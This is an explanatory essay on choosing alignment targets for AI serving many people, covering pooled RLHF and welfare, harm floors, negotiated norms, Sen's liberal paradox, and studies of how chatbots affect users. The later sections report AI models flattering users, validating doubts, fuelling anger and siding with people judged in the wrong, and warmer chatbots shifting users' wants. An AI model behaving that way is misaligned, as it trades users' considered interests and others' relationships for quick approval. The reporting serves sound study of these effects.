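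The running example has one question, so the vector is a single number. Let the feature difference between A and B be 1. Members of the majority then have a preference of +1, and members of the minority −4. The impact is the model's probability of giving A, minus ½, so it ranges from −½ to +½. The average preference is −1, so average welfare always equals the impact times −1.

| Model | Chance of A | Impact | Each of the 6 | Each of the 4 | Average |
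|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 100% | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Follows the shares of votes | 60% | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best model in which nobody loses more than 0.25 | 25% | −0.25 | −0.25 | +1 | +0.25 |
| Always gives B | 0% | −0.5 | −0.5 | +2 | +0.5 |

Always giving B produces the highest average welfare, but it leaves 6 people in 10 worse off than a coin flip would. A model that gives A 60% of the time, in proportion to the votes, produces slightly lower average welfare than one that flips a coin.

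### What training on pooled labels does to welfare

The model that follows the shares of votes has a counterpart in practice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF on pooled labels has the same effect on everyone's expected welfare as a much cruder procedure that picks an annotator at random for each question and gives the response that person would choose.

The proof uses the condition for the best fit. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels that favour the first response in choice $z$, and let $\hat p_z$ be the share that the fitted model predicts. At the best fit, the errors cancel out once each one is multiplied by the difference in features:

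$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(\mu_z - \hat p_z)\,\alpha_z\big] = 0.$$

Replacing the model's probabilities $\hat p_z$ with the annotators' shares $\mu_z$ therefore doesn't change the impact vector. Everyone's welfare depends only on that vector, so welfare doesn't change either.

The two procedures can give different answers. Suppose a model uses one feature, and the two responses to question 2 differ twice as much on that feature as the two responses to question 1. Annotators pick the response with more of the feature 70% of the time on question 1 and 50% of the time on question 2. If both questions are equally common, the best-fitting model picks that response about 54% of the time on question 1 and 58% of the time on question 2. The model's rate is 16 points too low on question 1 and 8 points too high on question 2, where each point counts double because the responses differ twice as much. People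 who like the feature therefore lose exactly as much on question 1 as they gain on question 2.

The result depends on this cancellation, so it requires training and deployment to have the same mix of questions. If users of the deployed model ask only question 1, the model's impact is about 0.04, whereas picking a random annotator would give 0.20. Developers often train on curated prompts that differ from what users later ask, so the equivalence will usually be only approximate.

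It also assumes that the deployed model gives each response as often as the fitted probabilities say. This stops being true when developers train harder against the reward. In the earlier calculation, training with $t = 5$ raised the chance of A from 60% to about 88%, which lowers average welfare from −0.1 to about −0.38 and leaves each member of the minority with a welfare of about −1.5. Zhong and colleagues cite later research on "preference collapse", in which this stage of training can nearly eliminate minority preferences even when the reward contains the right information. Describing a heavily optimised chatbot as a random annotator may therefore be too favourable.

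Pooled training also misses easy gains in welfare. In the running example, moving 1% of the total weight to labels from the minority lowers the chance of A from 60% to 59.4% and raises average welfare by 0.006. Moving 1% to labels from the majority lowers average welfare by 0.004. These effects average to zero when weighted by each group's share of the labels, which is 40% for the minority and 60% for the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that RLHF guarantees only that this average is zero. If the weights on the labels were the best possible for welfare, shifting weight towards any one source of labels would make no difference at the margin.

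A developer who knows who gave each label can therefore do better by reweighting them. If the majority's labels make up 25% of the total weight, the trained model gives A 25% of the time. In general, if the weights vary by person and question, ordinary training can reach the population's average preference vector, or any other weighted average of individual preferences.

### Limits on how much anyone may lose

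Always giving B maximises average welfare in the running example, but it benefits the 4 by making the 6 worse off. Many people would accept such a trade only up to a point. Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. A safety code limits harm, and a client can't get an exemption by showing that breaking it would be very profitable.

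Wojtowicz and colleagues express the same idea as a harm floor, a minimum level of welfare for each person. The designer looks for the impact with the highest average welfare among those that keep everyone at or above the floor. Each floor is a linear constraint on the set of possible impacts, so the problem remains easy to solve. In the running example, a floor of −0.25 rules out any impact that puts the majority below that level, and the best remaining model gives B three times out of four.

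They also prove that a floor is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the example, the majority starts with a combined weight of 0.6. Raising this to 1.6 makes the weighted sum 1.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = 0, so the designer no longer gains by moving further towards B. The minority's weight stays at 0.4 because its members are well above the floor. The extra weight of 1 is also the rate at which raising the majority's floor reduces average welfare, so raising the floor by 0.01 lowers the average by 0.01.

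A floor of zero would mean that nobody does worse than under a coin flip. On a single question that divides people, only the coin flip satisfies this. With more questions, a person's gains on one can offset their losses on another. Suppose the same ten people face a second, equally common question, on which each of the 6 prefers response P to response Q by 3 and each of the 4 prefers Q to P by 1. A model that always gives B and P leaves each of the 6 at +0.5 and each of the 4 at +0.75, so it meets the floor of zero without reducing total welfare. Following the majority on both questions would leave each of the 4 at −1.25. Because the floor applies to a person's average over all questions, it still allows a severe loss on one of them.

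Designers can also set each person's floor as a share of the most that person could gain, or let people bear larger losses when the public gains more. Wojtowicz and colleagues call the second idea public spirit and measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. In the running example with one question, always giving B lowers the welfare of each member of the majority by 0.5 and raises average welfare by the same amount, so people with a public spirit of at least one half would accept it. If public spirit is below one half, the rule permits only the coin flip.

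The measured harm depends on the baseline, and nobody's actual alternative to a chatbot is a coin flip between two of its answers. Suppose instead that an existing model always gives A, and the designer measures losses from there. A floor of −0.25 then allows the majority to lose at most 0.25 compared with always getting A, so the best permitted model gives A 75% of the time. Measured from a coin flip, the same floor led to a model that gives A 25% of the time. The framework can use either baseline, and Wojtowicz and colleagues use a general reference point in some of their rules, but a person has to choose it. They accept that whoever sets the weights and floors has power over the outcome, but reply that ordinary RLHF already involves these choices implicitly, and that stating them lets other people object.

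### Four sets of real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the framework to four existing collections of choices between two options:

- **Kidney allocation.** Respondents chose which of two patients should get a kidney. The data list five features for each patient, such as years on the waiting list and years of life gained. Each respondent made roughly 400 choices.
- **Food distribution.** Nineteen people with different roles in 412 Food Rescue, a charitable food programme, each made 45 choices between possible recipients of a donation, which differed in features such as poverty, distance and the date of the last donation.
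- **Trolley problems.** Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose which of two groups of characters a vehicle should spare, with 20 types of character. The analysis covers people who gave between 100 and 500 responses.
- **Chatbot responses.** The Community Alignment dataset contains more than 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 comparisons and used a language model to reduce the differences between responses to 15 interpretable features.

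The researchers estimated each person's preferences and assumed that a deployed model would face the same questions as those in the data. They then calculated the exact set of possible impacts and compared several models: the best for average welfare, the result of pooled RLHF, the result of picking an annotator at random, and the best under various harm floors.

On the chatbot data, all of these models except those with harm floors left some annotators worse off than a coin flip would, including the model that maximises average welfare. Annotators lose when their preferences point away from the impact vector, and the more strongly they hold those preferences, the more they lose. As choice precision rises, the gap between the best-off and worst-off annotators widens, because a decisive model helps or hurts people more consistently.

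Harm floors removed these losses by construction, but they lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. Most of the reduction came from a few annotators whose floors were hard to satisfy. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated that if one of these annotators had never taken part, the others would have fared noticeably better. A floor can therefore let a few people with unusual preferences hold back a model that suits nearly everyone else. Whether that is a fault depends on what those few people stand to lose. It seems excessive if an annotator only dislikes bullet points, but floors are meant to protect an annotator whom the model's answers would endanger.

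The random-annotator procedure gives a rough estimate of how much welfare pooled training loses on average. When labels are decisive and each person has equal weight, the procedure and pooled training have the same effects. The table shows how far the procedure falls short of the best possible average welfare, next to the average gap between the majority's and minority's shares of people on each question.

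| Choices | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Accuracy of the fitted preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

In the running example the loss is 120%, because average welfare is −0.1 when it could have been +0.5. None of the real datasets comes close. Even on the trolley problems, letting a random person decide each question achieves more than half of the possible gain over a coin flip. These figures give a developer a reason to look beyond pooled labels, but they aren't evidence that pooled labels routinely make people worse off on average. The stronger evidence for a welfare-based criterion is the spread around the average, which a single score for agreement with annotators would hide.

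Wojtowicz and colleagues say that people in the kidney and food data mostly agree about which features are good but differ over how much they matter, while people in the other two datasets often disagree about whether a feature is good or bad. The table only partly fits this description, because majorities were larger on the chatbot questions than on the food questions. Two chatbot responses differ on many features at once, so people who disagree about one feature may still prefer the same response.

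### What the welfare figures measure

All of these results assume that utility is a weighted sum of fixed features. A person who wants some detail but not too much violates this assumption if the only feature is the amount of detail. Wojtowicz and colleagues reply that the designer can add features, such as the square of the amount of detail, and the mathematics stays the same. They tested this by adding a squared term for every feature and comparing how well the models with and without these terms predicted choices that hadn't been used to fit them.

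The richer version was clearly better only for kidney allocation, where accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.1%. That is close to the highest accuracy possible, because respondents contradicted themselves on 6.9% of the questions they saw twice. The effect on welfare was small. If the squared terms were real, choosing a model as if utilities were linear would lower average welfare by about 1%. On the food and trolley data, the extra terms made predictions worse. On the chatbot data, they improved accuracy but made the predicted probabilities less reliable, and the potential welfare loss was 4%.

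This is good evidence that curvature in the chosen features doesn't drive the results, but it can't show that the features are the right ones. If none of the 15 features of a chatbot response captures whether a medical claim is true, a model may mislead a patient with no measured loss in her welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover only the preferences the features can represent, and they don't claim that 15 features are enough. The guarantees are exact only if training keeps the features fixed and adjusts their weights, but developers usually train the whole model.

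A more basic problem with the trolley results is that the fitted preferences predict only 60% of the choices left out of the fit and are overconfident. They score 1.0 on a standard measure that penalises confident mistakes, which is worse than the 0.69 they would get by giving every option a 50% chance. Estimates of how one person's participation affects another are also unstable. When Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's choices into two random halves and estimated these effects from each half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for kidney allocation but only 0.39 for chatbot responses and 0.08 for trolley problems. Overall averages may still be reliable despite this much noise, but it would be hard to defend a claim that the model harms a particular annotator, or that a particular annotator's presence harms the rest.

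The larger difficulty is what "welfare" means in these data. In the trolley problems, a high score means that the model acts on respondents' moral views. The kidney data have a similar problem, because the preference vectors belong to survey respondents rather than patients. If every respondent favours the patient who works longer hours and a model follows them, each respondent's measured welfare is as high as it can be, even if the kidneys go to the patients who gain the fewest years of life from them. The food data come from people involved in the programme, but their choices express judgments about who should get a donation, and the analysis doesn't measure how the food affects the people who eat it.

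Wojtowicz and colleagues accurately describe their data as preferences over these matters and present the results as illustrations of a method, but they don't address the gap between respondents' welfare and that of the people whose lives are at stake. For these three datasets, their comparison shows how well different models satisfy a panel's moral judgments, weighted by strength. This is closer to a refined preference-based criterion than to the social alignment that Korinek and Balwit describe. The chatbot data come closer to measuring people's own welfare.

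An analyst using this method could base utilities on patients' survival or reported quality of life rather than on choices, as long as a weighted sum of features predicts the chosen measure reasonably well. But someone has to collect that information from the people affected, including those who never use the system, such as the manager's colleagues and the women in the edited photos. Korinek and Balwit suggest impact assessments for AI, modelled on the environmental assessments that governments require before they build a highway or an airport. They would make these compulsory for government projects and for systems with broad effects on society, partly because operators have little incentive to look for harms to other people.

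## The case for negotiated norms instead of either target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system serving many people should follow norms its stakeholders could agree on, rather than target their combined preferences or combined welfare. These norms are social, legal and moral rules suited to the system's job. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a chatbot should avoid harmful language. They call this view contractualist, after the family of moral theories that base right and wrong on what people could agree to.

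For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest starting from what makes a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what the user wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them and leaves the decision to her. It puts her deeper values ahead of a passing request, and it may refuse to help her hurt someone. The assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but these norms determine how it uses them.

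If the target is a negotiated norm, people's answers are evidence of what it requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF often works this way already, because an annotator who judges whether a response is harmful is giving an example of what the norm against harm requires. If most annotators overlook an antisemitic trope, their verdict is still the target under a preference-based criterion, but on the contractualist view they have misread the norm. A developer might do better to ask the people most directly affected, who tend to know more about the harm.

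Some disagreements don't need a shared norm. When a system has little effect on outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each party run its own version. In the running example, if a response affects only the person who receives it, the 6 can have A and the 4 can have B. Measured against a coin flip, average welfare is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1, more than double the 0.5 from always giving B. The hard cases arise when one person's response affects somebody else.

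### The copyright veto

In the survey about copyrighted short stories, most users said they would enjoy a model that could generate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over such a model, and they give two possible justifications. The first comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Writers could reasonably reject a principle that lets others copy their work on the grounds that readers would enjoy it. The second justification is that everyone might prefer a veto once they had thought through its benefits and drawbacks.

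The second justification depends on the actual harms and benefits, so a welfarist could accept it. The first supports the veto even when copying would do more good than harm. Suppose 1,000 users would each pay up to $10 for the feature, and 10 writers would each lose $500 from it. A veto would block the feature even though the users would win a vote by 1,000 to 10 and, if a dollar is worth the same to everyone, would gain more ($10,000) than the writers would lose ($5,000).

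But the developer can then try to buy permission. If each user pays $7 and the writers share the money, each writer receives $700 for a loss of $500, and each user gets something worth $10 for $7. The users still get the feature despite the veto, but they now have to pay for it.

The weakness of a veto is that one person can block a deal by holding out. The other nine writers need at least $4,500 between them, so if one writer demands $6,000, no deal is possible, and 1,009 people lose one that would have suited them.

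### Arguments against aggregate targets

The copyright survey is evidence against matching preferences but not against a welfare criterion, which would count the writers' losses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also make three broader arguments, which apply differently to the two criteria.

People cannot always rank their own options. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without regarding them as equally good. If they were exactly equal to her, a slightly higher salary in the new country would decide the matter, but she may well be as torn as before. A utility function cannot represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A labelling screen that forces her to click on one option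 will record a preference she doesn't have.

Options that can't be ranked are a problem for both criteria, though not for every version of them. Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities assumes that people can rank everything. A plain vote doesn't need that assumption if undecided people can abstain. Among theories of welfare, hedonism avoids the problem in principle because it measures every life on one scale, but an objective list that includes both freedom and security doesn't avoid it. Comparisons between people are a further difficulty. It is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in real people's preferences, but most choices between two chatbot responses are nothing like choosing a country.

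The argument from central planning concerns a single powerful AI system that infers everyone's preferences and arranges the world to satisfy them as fully as possible. Ludwig von Mises, Friedrich Hayek and other Austrian economists argued that no planner could gather and process the information an economy depends on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add results from computer science showing that some problems of optimal planning under uncertainty have no general algorithm, and that others are too complex to solve exactly in large cases. Markets can sometimes reach a good outcome with exponentially less computation.

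At that scale, the argument counts equally against a planner that maximises satisfied preferences and one that maximises happiness. It counts little against a developer who applies either criterion to one chatbot. Fitting a reward model to clicks is routine, and average welfare takes one line of arithmetic to compute from an impact vector. The hardness results also concern finding the best possible plan, but a designer may only need one that is better than the alternatives.

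Third, every developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent AI has to raise money and obey a government. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think neither investors nor governments want impartial benevolence, and they expect a "tyranny of creator values" instead. Norms require less goodwill, because self-interested parties can all gain from common rules and institutions can penalize those who break them.

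This argument counts most against welfare maximisation, since a company that protects people who never use its product bears a cost and earns nothing from it. It also counts against matching the preferences of the whole public, but not those of paying users, because companies profit from satisfying their customers. The argument is a prediction about what developers will do, so it gives no reason to think welfare is the wrong standard. A regulator able to impose a norm on developers could also require them to measure welfare.

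### Rights and the liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen objects on moral grounds to welfarism, the view that how good a situation is depends only on the utilities of the people in it. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979), he criticises utilitarianism without disputing that consequences decide what is right. He argues that utilities alone give too little information to judge a situation, because two situations can have identical utilities and still differ in whether anyone's rights were violated or in where the utilities came from.

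In the running example, suppose A is a frank answer to people who ask how to leave their religion, and B is a refusal to answer. In one version, the 4 would face violence at home if the model gave frank answers, so they would each lose 4 units under A. In another, the 4 would never ask the question but can't bear the thought of others getting an answer, and they would also lose 4 units each. The sum favours B equally in both versions, but many people would accept B only in the first.

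Votes have the same fault. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the complaint that majority rule is illiberal, because someone who wants pink walls should be allowed to have them even if most of her neighbours would prefer white. He then proves that even a very small amount of this liberty can conflict with unanimous preferences.

His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and he likes it least if nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Now apply two principles:

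- **Liberty.** Each man decides whether he himself reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does. Prude prefers that nobody reads it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude reads". Lewd prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody".
- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should too. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads".

The combined ranking puts "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", "Lewd reads" above "nobody", and "nobody" above "Prude reads". Whatever society picks, one of the principles requires something else. The unanimity condition causes the conflict, although it looked like a bare minimum when the question was whether a reward model respects its annotators. Mapping Ignorance reports a more recent generalisation by the philosopher Hun Chung, who proved that the conflict can still arise when a theory of rights allows people to understand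 the same events differently, which some had hoped would ease it.

A welfarist drops the liberty principle. If each man gives his best outcome 2, his middle one 1 and his worst 0, and the numbers are comparable, the three social welfare functions agree:

| Outcome | Lewd | Prude | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Lewd reads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
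| Nobody reads | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All of them have Prude read a book he would rather throw away. If each man used his liberty, Prude would decline the book and Lewd would read it, which both like less than Prude reading it. So Prude might willingly agree to read the book if Lewd leaves it alone. That outcome is acceptable if the two men agreed to it but wrong if a planner imposed it, even though their rankings of the outcomes are the same either way. A welfarist can reply that Prude would resent being forced, which would lower his utility, but then the objection to forcing him depends on how much he minds.

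Sen's own remedy, rather than a contract, is to count the violation of a right as one of the things that make an outcome worse, to be weighed against others. Girdhar explains why Sen doesn't treat rights purely as limits on what each person may do, as the philosopher Robert Nozick did. If rights have no place in judging outcomes, a bystander who compares outcomes by utility will find no reason to stop a gang from attacking a lone victim when the gang's total gain exceeds the victim's loss.

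### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask what stakeholders could agree on, while Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), start from what a system's designers owe to the people it influences. They argue that two popular targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give a system too little guidance when it works in many fields and affects several parties at once. More seriously, neither target addresses the need to justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about what is valuable. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with whatever principles come out of a fair process.

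Under negotiated norms, a kidney-allocation program could maximize the years of life gained and still be misaligned if nobody could justify its rule to the patients it passes over. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel adds requirements beyond a fair process for AI systems that shape a society's main institutions. They must support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the people who are worst off.

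People's claims can also differ in strength. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* defends some randomness in automated decisions, using the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose a kidney would give one patient 10 more years and another 5, and their claims are in the same proportion. Maximising welfare gives the kidney to the first patient every time. A lottery weighted two to one gives the second patient a one-in-three chance, but lowers the expected gain from 10 years to about 8.3. The lottery doesn't settle whether the added fairness is worth that loss, and the patients would probably disagree about it.

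### What welfarists reply

Welfarists can reply that they can choose norms too, since copyright encourages people to write and a right to decide what one reads protects people from their neighbours. Ng (1981), in *Welfarism*, answers Sen this way, treating rights and moral principles as important tools for promoting welfare, with no authority of their own. Ng (1990) considers limiting welfarism to assessing consequences, which leaves open whether anything else makes an act right or wrong. Welfarists can also protect individuals directly, for example with harm floors.

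Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that the welfare effects of norms might justify them. They find agreement attractive because nobody has to accept a universal scale of better and worse consequences first. A religious conservative and a hedonist can both support a rule against impersonating people for different reasons. This is a good answer where a norm already has wide support, but it is less helpful when people have to draft or revise one. Negotiators deciding how long a copyright veto should last, for example, need to know how each option would affect writers and readers, which is some of the evidence a welfarist would collect.

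Welfarists can also separate a standard of rightness, which is what makes a choice right, from a decision procedure, which is the method someone uses to choose. A surgeon may judge her choices by the patient's health but follow a checklist while operating, because working out the best action at every moment would produce worse results. Similarly, a chatbot could follow simple negotiated rules while its evaluators judge those rules by how people fare. The argument from central planning then counts only against using welfare as a decision procedure.

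Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the distinction but answer that people dispute the standard itself. Judging rules by welfare requires someone to decide what welfare is and how to compare one person's with another's, and they doubt that people will ever agree on this. Whoever decides also holds power over everyone else. Gabriel and Keeling's demand for public justification applies to the welfare test as well as to the rules, because people can ask for reasons they could accept for both. But contractualists also need a standard for when an agreement is fair, and people disagree about fairness as they do about welfare.

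The most damaging reply is that negotiated outcomes depend on bargaining power. Suppose a developer and a group of writers can earn 10 together from a licensed story model. If neither earns anything without a deal, splitting the gain equally gives each side 5. Now suppose the developer could earn 6 alone by training on books that are out of copyright. The deal adds only 4, and an equal split of that gain leaves the developer with 8 and the writers with 2. The writers get less because the developer has a better alternative, even though their needs haven't changed. Some of those affected by AI systems, such as children, animals and people not yet born, can't bargain at all.

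Contractualists set conditions on which bargains count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require at least a fair starting position, and lean towards the stronger condition that nobody could reasonably reject the terms. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) also calls for fair deliberation in which no party can impose its view, and proposes approximations for when time and computing power are short. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* draws on John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Under those conditions, a developer might turn out to be a writer, and so has no reason to choose principles that let developers exploit a strong position.

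The veil doesn't clearly lead away from welfare, though. In the running example, someone who assumes she is equally likely to be any of the ten people will pick B, because A lowers her expected welfare by 1.0, the same amount by which it lowers average welfare. Harsanyi used this reasoning to argue for giving everyone's utility equal weight. Rawls avoided this result by assuming that people behind the veil don't know the odds, which leads them to protect whoever would be worst off.

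A fair starting position also weakens part of the practical case for norms. Self-interested developers were expected to accept norms because they stood to gain from them, but a developer who can get 8 has little reason to join a fairer negotiation that offers 5. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on new political and economic institutions. Where people haven't actually agreed on norms, they would let systems follow norms that people *would* agree to, but somebody then has to work out what those are. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) contrasts a similar proposal, in which a system anticipates the objections of affected people, with Jürgen Habermas's demand for actual discussion with them. It also cites evidence that language models' simulations of such discussions still fall short on contested ethical questions, both in the quality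 of deliberation and in how well they represent people's views.

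## Whether stated preferences track how people fare

Votes, negotiated norms and welfare estimates fitted to people's choices all rely on people having a fair idea of what is good for them. So do the figures in the running example. The analyst inferred that each member of the minority would lose 4 units under A from how strongly they prefer B. If they have misunderstood A and would really lose only 1 unit each, average welfare is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 higher under A, so the majority's choice is better. B is better only if the true loss is more than 1.5 units each. The majority may also be mistaken. If A actually leaves each of them 1 unit worse off, and the minority still loses 4 units each, B's advantage grows from 1.0 to 2.2.

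Most of the relevant studies measure welfare by experience, using people's reports of how lonely, anxious or satisfied they are. Someone who thinks welfare consists of having one's preferences met can accept the same results, but will read them as conflicts among a person's own preferences.

### Where the two come apart

Some preferences rest on false beliefs. A patient may prefer the chatbot answer that calls a herbal remedy safe to take with her heart medicine, because she doesn't know the two interact. Other preferences reflect a lack of self-control. A student who meant to stop at eleven may keep talking to a companion chatbot until two, and the three extra hours in the company's logs will look like enthusiasm.

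People who have had little may also learn to want less, a problem that Li traces to Sen. If chatbots have always handled someone's language badly, she may give the highest rating to a barely readable answer because it is better than she is used to. A system can also change what its users want. If a news app mostly shows a reader stories that outrage him, he may come to want more of them, and the app will then match his preferences very well.

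People sometimes want things that harm them because they care about someone else, and such preferences aren't mistakes. For example, a woman with a bad back may ask an assistant to plan her week around looking after her grandson. She gets what she wants, but her back gets worse. A developer would still be wrong to "correct" her preference.

The patient and the student would probably agree that they had chosen badly, so a defender of preferences can handle their cases fairly easily. Cases of adaptation and manipulation are harder because the person may sincerely endorse the preference that harms her.

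### Flattering answers

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

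OpenAI's update to GPT‑4o had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later described this as the wrong call. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

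The preferences in this case were quick reactions: thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used the model. OpenAI didn't report measuring how the update affected people's lives, so the episode is better evidence of a gap between quick approval and considered judgement than of a loss of welfare. It also offers some support for using preferences as the target, because feedback from a much larger group of users helped alert OpenAI to the problem within two days.

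In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how people rate flattery with how it affects their judgement. They first tested 11 language models on requests for advice and other personal questions. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

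In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people in the US recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot endorsed what the person had done in half of the conversations and disapproved in the other half. On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right than people with the disapproving one, and about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 0.5 points higher and their own likelihood of returning about 0.6 points higher. The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, where 1,605 people read a single reply while imagining themselves in somebody else's dispute.

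A developer who trained on these ratings would therefore make people less willing to make up after a quarrel. It is less clear that this would leave the users worse off, because Cheng and colleagues measured judgements and intentions, not well-being. Some of the harm would also fall on the other person in the quarrel, who never used the chatbot. In the live experiment, the researchers heard only one side of each story, so some people who felt vindicated may have been right. The comparison was also with a chatbot that disapproved rather than a neutral one, because people often took answers meant to be neutral as endorsement.

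Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average). The researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

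In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often mentioned objective advice. These choices are better informed than a thumbs-up because everyone had tried the alternatives. But nobody in this experiment had used a flattering chatbot for three weeks, so it doesn't show whether people would still choose one after feeling the effects.

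People also express different preferences when asked in the abstract. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked another 228 people what support they would want with a personal problem, they cared much less about getting emotional support from an AI than from someone close to them (a gap of 0.77 standard deviations). They valued practical advice and new perspectives about equally from either source. A developer who relied on this survey would build something closer to the neutral chatbot, even though people's choices favored the flattering one.

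### Weeks of use

The best evidence that a chatbot can change what its users want comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed personal interest in the user, while the most relationship-avoiding versions were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to use different versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday over four weeks. The table shows how much higher the relationship-seeking versions scored than the relationship-avoiding ones.

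| What people reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

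People found the warmer versions more engaging and came to want more AI companionship, but they were no healthier as a result. The margin of error on emotional health is only about 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a large average benefit or harm over the month is unlikely. A few people could still have been seriously harmed. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people exposed to relationship-seeking behaviour, it caused one extra person to grow sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less.

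People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only about 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Developers usually collect ratings after a single conversation, when this behaviour looks best. People did not rate the warmer versions as more helpful at any point in the month, so helpfulness ratings would have given developers a better guide to people's health than engagement ratings.

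Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial with 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once. A month later, the warmth of that conversation had made no detectable difference to whether they wanted AI companionship. The change in people's wants therefore seems to require repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from a five-day trial in which 992 people sought relationship advice. Changes in how competent, useful and close people found the chatbot came mainly from repeated use, and less from whether it tailored its answers to them. So a developer can shape people's attitudes without intending to.

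People also show a preference when they act on a chatbot's advice, and here too the link with well-being is weak. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave people in a UK trial of 2,302 participants a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about matters such as their health. About 75% said they followed its advice, but it did not improve their well-being. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the rate was 60% even for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, and that the researchers asked about well-being again two weeks later. One short conversation may be too little to change how someone's life is going, so this null result is weaker evidence than the one from a month of daily use.

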